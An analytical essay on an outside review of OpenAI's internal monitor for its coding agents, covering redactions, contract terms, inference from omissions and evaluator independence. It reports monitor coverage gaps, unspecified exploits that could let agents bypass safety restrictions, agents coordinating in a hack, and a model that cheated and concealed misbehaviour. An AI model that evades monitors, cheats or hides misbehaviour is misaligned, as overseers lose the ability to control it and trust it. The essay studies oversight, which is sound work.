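A description of what was removed can be too precise, though. If the evaluator wrote that the company had removed the name of a training tool whose agents nobody monitors, an agent that read this would know what to look for. The evaluator could instead write that the company had removed a detail about the monitor's coverage. Security may therefore justify letting the company check the wording of a description, but not forbidding descriptions altogether.

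### Trade secrets

A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In the invented finding, a rival could learn from the figure of 4,000 jobs a day how much training work the company has handed over to agents. In a real review of monitoring, the monitor's prompts and code could be trade secrets, as could the design of an unreleased model.

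Evaluators can often report their findings without revealing such secrets. The public summary gives the monitor's coverage in percentages, so readers can judge it without knowing how many agents OpenAI runs. A bad result is also hard to call a trade secret, because a rival would gain little from learning that a monitor had missed some traffic, though it might use the finding in its advertising.

Telling readers that a company removed figures about its training work gives a rival almost nothing. Disclosure is harder when the existence of something is the secret, such as a training method unknown to outsiders. METR faced this problem at Anthropic in the autumn. Even then, an evaluator can say whether a finding depends on redacted information without hinting at what that information is, and METR had the right to do so at Anthropic.

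### Employees and third parties

Readers don't need Maria Lund's name to judge the monitor, and publishing it could expose her to blame for a decision her managers had approved. Anonymity also helps the evaluators. Rein and Kaufman interviewed about a dozen people at OpenAI, and staff probably speak more freely when they know their names won't appear.

An agent's transcripts may also contain other people's information, such as customers' data, private messages or a supplier's code. Sometimes the flaw is in a supplier's software, so the company can't fix it alone and has to give the supplier time to fix it. Privacy law or a contract may also require the company to remove material.

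Saying that a company removed employees' names normally harms nobody, except when the team is very small. If three people built the monitor, a note that the missing passage was a criticism from one of them comes close to naming the critic. The evaluator can avoid this by describing the criticism without saying who made it.

### Reputation and legal exposure

The words "to save money" would make the imaginary company look bad. If an unmonitored agent later caused damage, the sentence could also serve as evidence in court that the company had known about the gap and accepted it to cut costs. The company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to remove the sentence.

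Some requests of this kind are fair. The evaluator may have misunderstood why the monitoring stopped, and perhaps the cause was a software fault, not money. A draft may also repeat confidential legal advice. OpenAI says it reviews outside testers' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which protects readers from mistakes as well as the company. But removing a statement that is true and merely embarrassing defeats much of the purpose of hiring an outsider.

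Companies seldom give embarrassment as a reason for keeping findings confidential, so it is hard to know how often it plays a part. OpenAI's communications staff were among those who had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. But communications staff handle most of what a company publishes, so their involvement doesn't prove that they edited the post to protect OpenAI's image.

Of the four reasons, only protecting the company's reputation supports a broad ban on describing redactions. If an evaluator writes that the missing material made the monitoring look worse, that sentence doesn't help attackers or rivals, but it damages the company's reputation nearly as much as the material itself would have.

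OpenAI may have settled the terms of the October review out of caution rather than to protect its reputation. A lawyer drafting a contract for an unfamiliar kind of review may claim every available right. OpenAI also accepted a redaction summary statement in METR's August report on the Hugging Face hack, even though the hack was surely more embarrassing than gaps in a monitor.

### Describing the invented redaction

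If the imaginary company had its way on all four points, the evaluator could still publish something like this:

> The monitor does not read the work of agents that use one internal tool. The company removed the tool's name for security reasons and some figures about its use as trade secrets. It also removed our account of how the gap arose. Agents that use the tool do sensitive work, and the gap lowers our confidence in the monitor.

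The attacker doesn't get the name, the rival doesn't get the figures, and Maria Lund stays anonymous. Readers learn that there is a gap and that it matters. They aren't told that the company was saving money, but they know it withheld an explanation, so a journalist or a regulator could ask for it.

If the company insists that even this reveals too much, the evaluator could write only that the company removed one finding about coverage, and that the finding lowered the evaluator's confidence in the monitor. Most readers would still get what they needed from the review.

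### OpenAI's published contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published some of the contract language it uses with outside testers, in an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. The excerpts, which OpenAI calls illustrative, come from agreements for testing models before release. The October review tested a monitoring system, and OpenAI and METR arranged it months later, so its agreement may have been different.

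The excerpts define "Confidential Information" broadly. It includes "any information, materials or knowledge regarding OpenAI and its business" that the tester receives or can access during the work. It also includes whatever the tester produces and the terms of the agreement itself. It excludes information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that the tester properly received from someone else.

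This definition doesn't depend on any of the four reasons, so a fact can be confidential even if its release would harm nobody. The tester's own findings are confidential too, and so, presumably, is any description of a redaction, since the tester would have produced it. A tester with this contract would therefore need another clause to give it the right to describe redactions. The contract's terms are also confidential, so the tester would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers that it lacked this right. METR did tell readers this about the October review, so either its agreement was less strict or OpenAI consented.

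The tester may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but it must get OpenAI's written permission to disclose Confidential Information and submit the text for written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". The excerpts do not set a deadline for OpenAI's answer or list the grounds on which it may refuse. OpenAI says in the same post that it tries to enable publications that advance the understanding of safety, but a tester whose text was rejected could not use these clauses to enforce that principle.

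Some of the restrictions loosen when OpenAI releases the model. The definition of a "Non-Public Model" depends on whether the model is still unreleased on the proposed publication date, and one clause lets researchers publish results from a version that anyone can use. These terms make sense for a model that will be on sale within weeks. But OpenAI has no reason to release its internal monitoring system, so they would be of little help to someone who had tested it.

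In the excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses a piece of information, unless the information is a trade secret, in which case the duty lasts as long as the secret does. If the agreement for the October review had the same limit, Rein and Kaufman could start talking in the summer of 2028 about much of what OpenAI had shown them. They could probably say that OpenAI had left some agents unmonitored for two months, but they would still have to keep the monitor's code confidential if it was a trade secret.

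This limit may be less useful than it looks. It is unclear when the two years would start for a flaw the evaluators discovered themselves, since OpenAI never disclosed it to them. The evaluators would also have to judge what counts as a trade secret, and OpenAI could sue if it disagreed. And the excerpts may come from more than one contract, since the term for the tester is "Supplier" in the broad definition but "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" in the clause with the time limit. Some testers may therefore have signed a contract with the broad definition but no time limit.

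### What other developers allow

OpenAI's terms look fairly ordinary compared with the little that other developers have published. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, surveyed AI companies about their safety practices. It asked what outside evaluators could publish after testing an unreleased model. Companies could choose more than one answer, from publishing without the company's approval to keeping the findings internal.

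| Company | Outside tests before release | What evaluators could publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes | Freely, if they test the released model themselves; with OpenAI's approval, if they write about the period before release |
| Zhipu AI | Yes, by organisations it preferred not to name | Four arrangements, from publication without approval to reports that the company reviews and may redact |
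| xAI | None | Not applicable |

OpenAI added that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. When it writes its own summary of an evaluator's findings, it shows the summary to the evaluator before release.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI selected more generous terms on paper than OpenAI, including an advance commitment to reproduce an independent report in full. But Zhipu didn't explain which arrangements applied to which evaluators, and it wrote that it "intend[s]" to share its model with them, so some of its answers may describe plans rather than current practice. Outsiders can't check those answers without knowing who the evaluators are. OpenAI described stricter terms but named the organisations, whose published reports anyone can read.

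None of the survey's options mentioned a right to describe redactions. The same option covered evaluators whose text the company might redact, whether or not they could tell readers about the cuts. This suggests that few people considered the right a separate term in 2025. By the following spring, four large developers had accepted a redaction summary statement in METR's Frontier Risk Report, so companies can evidently tolerate one.

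### METR's own precautions

METR has its own reason to keep secrets, since a developer that stopped trusting it could withdraw its access. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its staff may see. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, the researchers refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only those working on the evaluation can read what the model produces. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

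Under the policy, staff should base their comments about AI companies on public information and avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no developer is close to a certain capability, except in official communications. A METR employee who had read the whole internal report would therefore have had to be careful in conversation, even without pressure from OpenAI.

METR warns that staff should not confirm that they lack access to something, because people can work out the rest by elimination. This slightly supports OpenAI's case, since statements about redactions can leak information in the same way. If METR told readers that nothing important was missing from nine reports but said nothing about a tenth, readers would infer that the tenth was missing something important. A company may therefore want to agree on the form of such statements before anyone knows what the evaluators will find.

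METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own on 31 August. In March, attackers found an app that a METR researcher had put online with faulty authentication. They stole a key for AI models and over three weeks used up about $600,000 in credits that the models' developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for models that were already public.

In early May, attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to the newest models. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished evaluations exposed. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but it contained some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR fixed it and paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or reached any private data. It has since hired a head of security.

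These incidents give a company a fair reason to limit what METR stores. If METR's computers held a copy of the internal report, it would be worth stealing, and OpenAI avoided that risk by keeping the evaluators' work on its own devices. The incidents may also help explain why METR's leaders got only a redacted version, though OpenAI may not have known about the incidents when it settled the terms. METR told the affected developer about the March theft at the time, but hasn't named the developer.

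The incidents don't support a ban on describing redactions, because theft is a risk only for information that METR hasn't published. After closing both flaws, METR explained in its own post how they had arisen, which shows how much an organisation can safely say about its failures. METR showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording.

### The dismissed researchers

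Confidentiality rules also apply to a company's own staff, who have to decide what they may tell an evaluator. In early October 2026, three weeks before the public summary appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's account of the Journal's report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

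OpenAI confirmed the dismissals but not that detail. Its spokesperson said the three had handled sensitive information outside the company's procedures and had broken its trust (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later, OpenAI added that they had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI gave Forlini no specific reasons for the dismissals and did not link them to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

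Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, and he said that talking to METR was his job. He said publicly that OpenAI had fired him for how he communicated with METR, and that it had given him this reason verbally but not in writing.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety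 ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Wang's case seems to have had little to do with outside evaluators. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked IT to remove her access, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a September news article about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

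The two accounts differ most directly on whether the rules were clear. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general policy on sensitive information but hadn't worked out how it applied to this kind of investigation. Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI hasn't published what the three shared or which rules it believes they broke. A company has a fair reason not to discuss personnel cases in public, though these employees have asked for more clarity themselves.

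None of these accounts connects the dismissals with the October review. Rein and Kaufman had left OpenAI seven weeks before the news broke, so the news can't have affected what staff told them, but it could affect later reviews. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably tell an evaluator less. The evaluator may never find out what a nervous employee left out, whereas they would know what a company had redacted from their report. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

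## What can a reader infer from a summary whose omissions cannot be described?

The public summary could mislead a reader by stating something false, for example that the monitor reads all of an agent's work when it reads half. It could also mislead by omitting a detail, such as how an exploit works, or a whole finding, such as the existence of a second exploit. METR's endorsement of each published finding rules out false statements that METR knew about, but not omissions.

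A reader can allow for a missing detail if METR marks the gap. Readers know the effect of the exploit whose details OpenAI redacted, but they can't tell how easily an agent could have discovered it. Omissions can also make OpenAI look worse. METR noted that the monitor might itself catch an agent trying to use one of the other weaknesses, and that weakness would have looked more serious if OpenAI had removed the remark.

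A missing finding is harder to allow for, because nothing in the text shows that it exists. The reader can only estimate the chance that there is such a finding, given that the summary doesn't mention it.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an internal report contains a serious finding beyond the flaws they already know about. The public summary mentions no such finding. The more likely the company would be to cut a finding of that kind, the less its absence should reassure the reader.

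If the evaluators made a further serious finding in 300 of 1,000 reviews like this one, and the company cut such findings 80% of the time, it would remove 240 and let 60 through. The other 940 summaries would contain no such finding, 700 because there was none and 240 because the company cut it. For a reader who sees no such finding in a summary, the chance that the evaluators made one would fall only from 30% to about 26%.

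If the company cuts such findings only 10% of the time, it removes 30 of the 300. That leaves 730 summaries that report no serious finding, 30 of which omit one, so the chance that such a summary omits a serious finding falls to about 4%. In general, if *p* is the starting chance of a serious finding and *c* is the chance that the company cuts it, the chance that a summary reporting none omits one is *pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*).

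So the same text can provide strong reassurance or almost none, and the reader can't tell which from the text alone. A reader who thinks the two cut rates are equally likely should estimate about 16%.

### Adding a statement about redactions

Now suppose the evaluators can tell readers whether the company removed anything important. Importance is a matter of judgement, so they won't do this perfectly. Suppose they warn readers in 90% of the cases where the company cut a serious finding. They also warn readers in 10% of the reviews without such a finding, because the company removed something else that mattered.

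For the company that cuts 80% of serious findings, the evaluators would warn readers in 216 of the 240 cases where a serious finding was cut and in 70 of the 700 others. A summary with a warning would therefore have a 76% chance of omitting a serious finding. The evaluators would publish a clean statement in the remaining 654 cases, and only 24 of those summaries would omit a serious finding.

| What readers learn from the evaluators | Company cuts 80% of serious findings | Company cuts 10% |
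|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the evaluators can't comment | 26% | 4% |
| The company removed nothing important | 4% | 0.5% |
| The company removed something important | 76% | 28% |

A summary from the stricter company with a clean statement is about as reassuring as a summary from the more lenient company with no statement. The reader needs to know less about the company's habits, because someone who has seen the full report has checked.

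A missing statement is harder to interpret if the evaluators need the company's consent. Suppose the stricter company approves every clean statement and refuses every warning. If readers knew that the evaluators had asked for consent in every case, they could treat a missing statement as a warning and put the chance at 76%. If the evaluators never asked, readers would learn nothing from its absence and the chance would stay at 26%. A reader who thought the evaluators were as likely to have asked as not would put it at about 37%.

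METR told readers that it had no unilateral right to describe redactions at OpenAI. This gives an innocent explanation for the missing statement, so readers have less reason to treat its absence as a warning. Knowing whether METR asked OpenAI to approve a statement anyway would help them more.

### Findings left out for brevity

A summary that the two sides agreed to keep short can leave out findings even if the company redacts nothing. Suppose the evaluators omit 20% of serious findings for lack of space, and the company then cuts 10% of the rest. Of the 300 serious findings, the evaluators leave out 60 and the company removes 24. If the summary reports no serious finding, there is now an 11% chance that one is missing.

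Even a perfectly reliable redaction summary statement would lower this only to about 8%, because it covers the company's cuts and not what the evaluators chose to leave out. METR could truthfully write that OpenAI had redacted nothing important even if METR itself had left out half of what it found. The 20% is probably too high for METR, though, which had strong reason to give its limited space to the most serious findings.

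An evaluator can deal with both kinds of omission by describing its findings as a whole. In March, METR (2026) announced that Rein had discovered several new vulnerabilities in his exercise at Anthropic, and that none "severely undermine major claims" in Anthropic's risk report on the model Opus 4.6. This statement covers every vulnerability from the exercise, whether or not METR published it. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rule out an unpublished vulnerability that would overturn Anthropic's main conclusions, though given the qualifiers "severely" and "major", some could still be quite serious.

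METR could have written a sentence comparing its findings with what OpenAI had already told the public about its monitor, and OpenAI could hardly have called that sentence a security risk. Bot Mutiny mentions no such sentence in its account of the October review.

### Why buyers distrust a silent seller

Economists have studied a similar problem, which is what a buyer should infer when a seller keeps quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a law requiring sellers to disclose facts adds anything to a law against lying. In one of his examples, a seller offers apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but may not lie.

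Suppose a box of apples is labelled "at least six". The buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, an unlabelled box must be empty, since a seller with even one apple would have mentioned it. Sellers therefore do best to give the exact number, and a law requiring disclosure adds nothing.

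Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but can't misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever he conceals is bad, so he reveals everything. This works only if buyers can detect that something is missing. As Milgrom pointed out, they must in effect be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." A redaction summary statement partly meets this condition, because an outsider who has seen the full report vouches for the published one.

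Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, which is closer to the position of someone reading a short summary. Suppose a label has room for three of a product's ten test scores and shows a 9 and two 8s. The salesman has picked the best three, so the buyer should conclude that the other seven are no higher than 8. Some may be terrible, but the buyer has no reason to assume that all are.

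### When silence is harder to read

Silence is weaker evidence of bad news if disclosure has other drawbacks, such as helping a competitor. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. As Zhu explains in lecture slides on the paper, a manager publishes news above a certain threshold and withholds the rest.

Suppose, in Grossman's apple example, that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that buyers pay for the number they expect, and that labelling a box costs the seller as much as ten apples. A seller with 15 apples would have only five apples' worth left after paying for a label, and would do better to accept the price of an average unlabelled box. Sellers with more than 20 apples will use labels and the rest won't, so an unlabelled box holds ten apples on average. Buyers should still expect fewer apples in an unlabelled box than in a labelled one,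 but they would be wrong to assume that it is empty.

More sellers keep quiet when disclosure costs more, a result of Verrecchia's that Richarson (2001) also describes in *Discretionary Disclosure*. If a label cost as much as 20 apples, only sellers with more than 40 would use one. Zhu adds that this cost may fall over time, which could help explain why companies publish some accounting figures late.

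In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) looked at why managers also keep quiet about things that wouldn't help a competitor, such as forecasts of their annual earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any news to withhold. Suppose labels are free again, but half of the sellers have never counted their apples and can't prove that they haven't. An unlabelled box may now come from a seller who doesn't know what is in it, so buyers should expect about 41 apples. Sellers who have counted fewer than that can leave their boxes unlabelled and pass for sellers who haven't counted.

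### Which of these models fits the October review?

None of these economists wrote about AI companies or safety reviews, so applying their work to the October review is an analogy.

The rule against lying fits this review reasonably well, since METR stands behind the findings it published. Verrecchia's disclosure costs also fit, because OpenAI has good security reasons to withhold the working details of an exploit. A reader can therefore infer little from their absence about how bad the rest of the internal report is.

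A general statement about redactions would be much less harmful to publish, so Grossman's buyer would be suspicious if OpenAI refused to allow one after reading the internal report. The terms themselves don't justify the same suspicion, because METR and OpenAI probably agreed on them before the internal report was written. If so, the terms reveal nothing about what the report contains.

Dye's model, in which the buyer doesn't know whether the seller has counted the apples, may fit best. Readers know that OpenAI holds a 61-page internal report, but not whether it contains a serious finding that the public summary lacks. Most of those pages could be evidence for the published findings.

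All of these models also assume that the seller loses something by staying silent. OpenAI may lose very little if a few careful readers of METR's website become suspicious, since most of its customers will never read the post. It would then have less reason than Grossman's seller to prove that it has nothing to hide.

The models also assume a single seller who decides what to reveal, whereas METR and OpenAI both shaped the public summary. If METR chose the most serious findings for its short post, the inference is the opposite of Milgrom's, and anything METR left out for brevity should be no worse than the mildest finding it published. One of the milder findings is the exploit for two internal tools that METR did not validate. This is fairly reassuring about METR's own omissions, but the inference doesn't apply to anything OpenAI removed.

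### Do the 10% and 0.1% figures measure the same thing?

The public summary's unfavorable findings are the best evidence of how much OpenAI would cut. For example, the Reuters story carried by KSEV Radio reports that OpenAI's Codex agents could in principle have bypassed safety restrictions and done anything the person running them could do. A company that cut most of the serious findings would probably have cut that one.

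METR estimated that on the order of 10% of eligible internal Codex traffic probably went unmonitored between May and July, which looks even more awkward for OpenAI. In March, according to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups, and that it was working to close the gap. The two figures seem to show that OpenAI understated the problem a hundredfold.

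The two figures measure different things, however. OpenAI's figure seems to count traffic from setups that the monitor didn't cover at all. METR's 10% is the share of eligible traffic, meaning traffic OpenAI intended to monitor, that the monitor missed because of a technical gap. OpenAI could therefore count an agent as covered even if the monitor didn't read some of its work.

OpenAI's March figure of 0.1% is better compared with another METR estimate, that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. That leaves 0.8% that was not, at least eight times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI could still have been right in March, since new tools and agents may have come into use before METR made its estimate. METR and OpenAI may also have counted different kinds of traffic.

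If METR's two estimates apply to the same traffic, nearly 11% of internal Codex traffic went unread. Of every 1,000 units, eight were never meant to reach a monitor, and the monitor missed roughly 99 of the other 992, for a total of about 107. OpenAI's March figure of less than 0.1% would correspond to the first group, and would make it fewer than one unit in 1,000 instead of eight.

METR's 10% is also a rough estimate for May to July and doesn't show whether the monitor had the same gap in March, so the two figures don't prove that OpenAI's statement was false. But someone who read in March that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside coverage could easily have assumed that the monitor was reading nearly everything else. That assumption would have been wrong by the summer, and an outsider could not have discovered the error from OpenAI's figure.

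OpenAI let METR publish an estimate that makes this comparison possible, although it could have called the number sensitive. That counts in OpenAI's favour, though perhaps only slightly. Rein and Kaufman explain that one of the exercise's two main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored, so a summary without any coverage figures would have looked odd.

Suppose again that a company is equally likely to cut 80% of serious findings or only 10%, and that the reader then sees one serious finding in the summary. A company that cuts 80% would have left that finding in 20% of the time, and one that cuts 10% would have left it in 90% of the time. Seeing the finding therefore lowers the chance that the company cuts 80% from 50% to about 18%, and the chance that there is another, hidden serious finding from 16% to about 9%.

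Each additional serious finding in the summary would lower the chance further if OpenAI treated all findings alike, but it may not have. By the time the summary came out, OpenAI had fixed the gap behind the 10% estimate and, by its own account, the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The published findings are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI treats flaws it considers fixed than of how it treats unfixed ones. A reader mainly worried about an unfixed flaw should stay closer to 26% than to 9%.

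## Were the evaluators independent under these terms?

The evaluators were partly independent. Rein and Kaufman seem to have chosen their own methods and reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled what they could see and had the final say over what METR published. METR also needs AI companies' cooperation for its future work, and some of its staff have personal ties to those companies. Critics think a review on such terms shouldn't count as independent at all, but they have mostly argued this about METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and the argument applies less well to the October review.

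### What the evaluators controlled

Independence includes being able to ask important questions, and Rein and Kaufman seem to have asked them. They examined how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could defeat the monitor, which are probably the two most important things to know about such a system. OpenAI is unlikely to have pushed the topic on them, since Rein had tested Anthropic's monitoring in March and monitoring is central to Redwood Research's work. It is less clear who decided to leave out the changes OpenAI was making to the monitor that summer. There was a good reason to leave them out, since unfinished changes are hard to test, but as a result the public learned about a version that OpenAI was already expanding.

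OpenAI decided what the evaluators could see. It showed them a great deal, but the limits on their access kept them from checking whether any agent had used the gaps they found, which many readers would most like to know. The escort may also have mattered a little, because an engineer may be less frank about a monitor's faults with an escort in the room, but it is unclear whether the escort sat in on the interviews.

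The evaluators seem to have been free to choose their methods. They read code, questioned engineers and looked for weaknesses as an attacker would. However, they depended on OpenAI for data, and it hadn't logged everything they needed.

OpenAI probably didn't pay METR for the October review, because METR takes no money from AI companies. METR did the August investigation without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Redwood Research's arrangement may have been different. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the August investigation, was contracting with METR at the time, and Kaufman may have had a similar arrangement. If so, the two organisations were less separate than they appear.

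Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the evaluators' conclusions. METR endorses each published finding, and some are harsh. Constantin quotes METR's view that the monitoring system must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from OpenAI's own agents. The version Rein and Kaufman tested fell short of that standard.

The evaluators had the least independence over publication. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should keep "full editorial control". More than 100 researchers and others signed it on 18 September. The October review clearly does not meet that condition. METR, one of the forum's twelve member research organisations, had accepted OpenAI's terms and finished the on-site work before the letter appeared, so it didn't break a promise. But a month after the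 letter, it published the public summary under terms that the forum had just called inadequate.

The October review does better on the letter's other conditions. OpenAI doesn't own or govern METR, no known payment depended on the findings, and METR told readers about its access and the main terms.

METR was also free to turn OpenAI down. It is less clear whether Rein and Kaufman could have left halfway through and explained why. Under the sample contracts OpenAI has published, much of what a departing evaluator might want to say would be confidential. If evaluators can't explain why they left, the public sees only that no report appeared, and a walkout puts little pressure on the company.

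### Who funds METR and Redwood Research?

METR's money comes mostly from donors. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. In 2024, it received support through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors to fund nonprofit work. Redwood Research has also relied on philanthropy, including large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of AI safety research.

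AI companies do give METR free use of their models. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth at public prices during the Hugging Face investigation, at OpenAI's expense. METR could afford to pay for that itself, since it is only about half a percent of the $71 million. Its free use across all projects is presumably worth much more. But METR couldn't buy three weeks with OpenAI's codebase, or early access to an unreleased model, at any price. METR therefore depends on OpenAI mostly for access, and refusing payment doesn't change that.

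Donors can have a stake in AI companies too. Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It received nothing from the companies themselves. The gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control. Still, many of these donors probably own shares in their employers, which Transluce might evaluate.

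When an evaluator says it takes no money from AI companies, as METR does, readers still don't know whether its donors have invested in those companies. They would know if the evaluator also published a figure like Transluce's.

### Personal ties to AI companies

METR has written that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and praises METR's candour, but thinks it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects METR would have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the same standard.

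Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give evaluators such as METR permanent access to AI companies, like the access bank supervisors have to banks. The three-week pilot at OpenAI was much more limited, but METR's disclosure refers to AI companies in general, so the concern applies to OpenAI as well.

People also move between evaluators and companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives two examples from METR. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. One evaluator in METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic had been talking to Anthropic about a job.

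Neither case breaks the AI Evaluator Forum's written standard, which covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. Scientific journals usually have stricter rules. PNAS, for example, treats an author's interests as relevant for 48 months. Bak-Coleman objects that the checklist in the Frontier Risk Report doesn't mention Cunningham's old job. However, METR itself disclosed the job talks at Anthropic, which the forum's standard didn't require.

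If either person's conflict of interest softened METR's work, the effect is hard to see in the published results. The Frontier Risk Report warned that agents inside all four companies, including OpenAI, could plausibly have started running without human permission. The November study suggested that Anthropic's public description of its speed-up was less informative than it should have been. Neither example comes from the October review.

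Other critics suspect the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing AI disasters. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that most of the forum's members relied on effective altruist money as they grew. People from that movement might be expected to exaggerate what AI could do wrong, whereas someone hoping for a job at OpenAI might play it down. These pressures needn't cancel out, because an evaluator could overstate the danger of AI in general and still be lenient toward a company where it has friends.

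### The critics' argument

After METR and Redwood Research published their report on the Hugging Face hack in August, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, criticized the review by comparing it with a plane-crash investigation. In a crash investigation, the airline doesn't redact the report or choose which dates the investigators may study. OpenAI limited the dates and questions that METR and Redwood could examine, and it could redact their report.

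In an online discussion of the August report, one commenter argued that no other industry would have called it independent. The commenter thought the investigators had done good work under bad terms, and blamed OpenAI for imposing those terms and then taking the credit. Another commenter was glad that OpenAI had let outsiders in but thought the team was far too small and its task too narrow.

Neither Wildeford nor these commenters were discussing the October review, which seems to have drawn much less argument. The closest thing to a published criticism may be Bot Mutiny's list of what the public account left out, which contains no accusation that OpenAI compromised the evaluators. The plane-crash comparison also fits the October review less well, because Rein and Kaufman were more like outside engineers whom an airline had invited to look for cracks than accident investigators.

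The critics' general argument can still be tried on the October review. It has three premises:

1. A company that controls access and publication can shape what outsiders report.
2. Evaluators who want the company to invite them back have a reason to accept this.
3. The company still gets the credit for an independent review.

#### Could OpenAI shape the report?

OpenAI could prevent a finding by withholding a document, or hide one by redacting a passage, without lying or asking anyone else to lie. It might not have to act in bad faith, because the information a company most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. A person with knowledge of past reviews made this point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), and said that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

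OpenAI had the power to shape the account, but it allowed several embarrassing findings to be included, and there is no evidence that it used that power to mislead anyone.

#### Did METR have a reason to go along with it?

Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard can't address the incentive to keep future access. Even without a threat, evaluators know that the company can choose not to invite them back, and no checklist about shares or salaries will show whether this influences them.

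METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, presents the Frontier Risk Report as the product of "unprecedented access" to the companies' models and information. If companies stopped inviting METR in, it could no longer do some of its best research and would perhaps lose some of its appeal to donors. But METR would presumably also lose donors who pay for independent research if it seemed to be doing public relations for OpenAI.

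An evaluator that hopes for future access might accept poor terms or soften its findings. There is some evidence of the first. METR published the Frontier Risk Report in May without letting any company approve the text, then accepted narrower terms for the October review. But METR may have cared more about getting into the codebase than about publishing the results, which would be defensible for a pilot.

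There is little evidence that METR softened its findings. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI still gave METR access twice over the summer. But one summer isn't enough to tell how OpenAI would react to much worse findings, and the hack gave OpenAI an unusual reason to want outsiders involved in August.

One commenter on the August report thought METR should have publicly withdrawn once it learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the period OpenAI let it study. Another pointed out that METR had some leverage, because OpenAI had already announced the investigation and a walkout would have looked bad. But withdrawing might have meant no outside report. METR stayed, and OpenAI invited the team back twice to see more data. This suggests that asking for more from inside the review can work, though it didn't persuade OpenAI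 to widen the scope.

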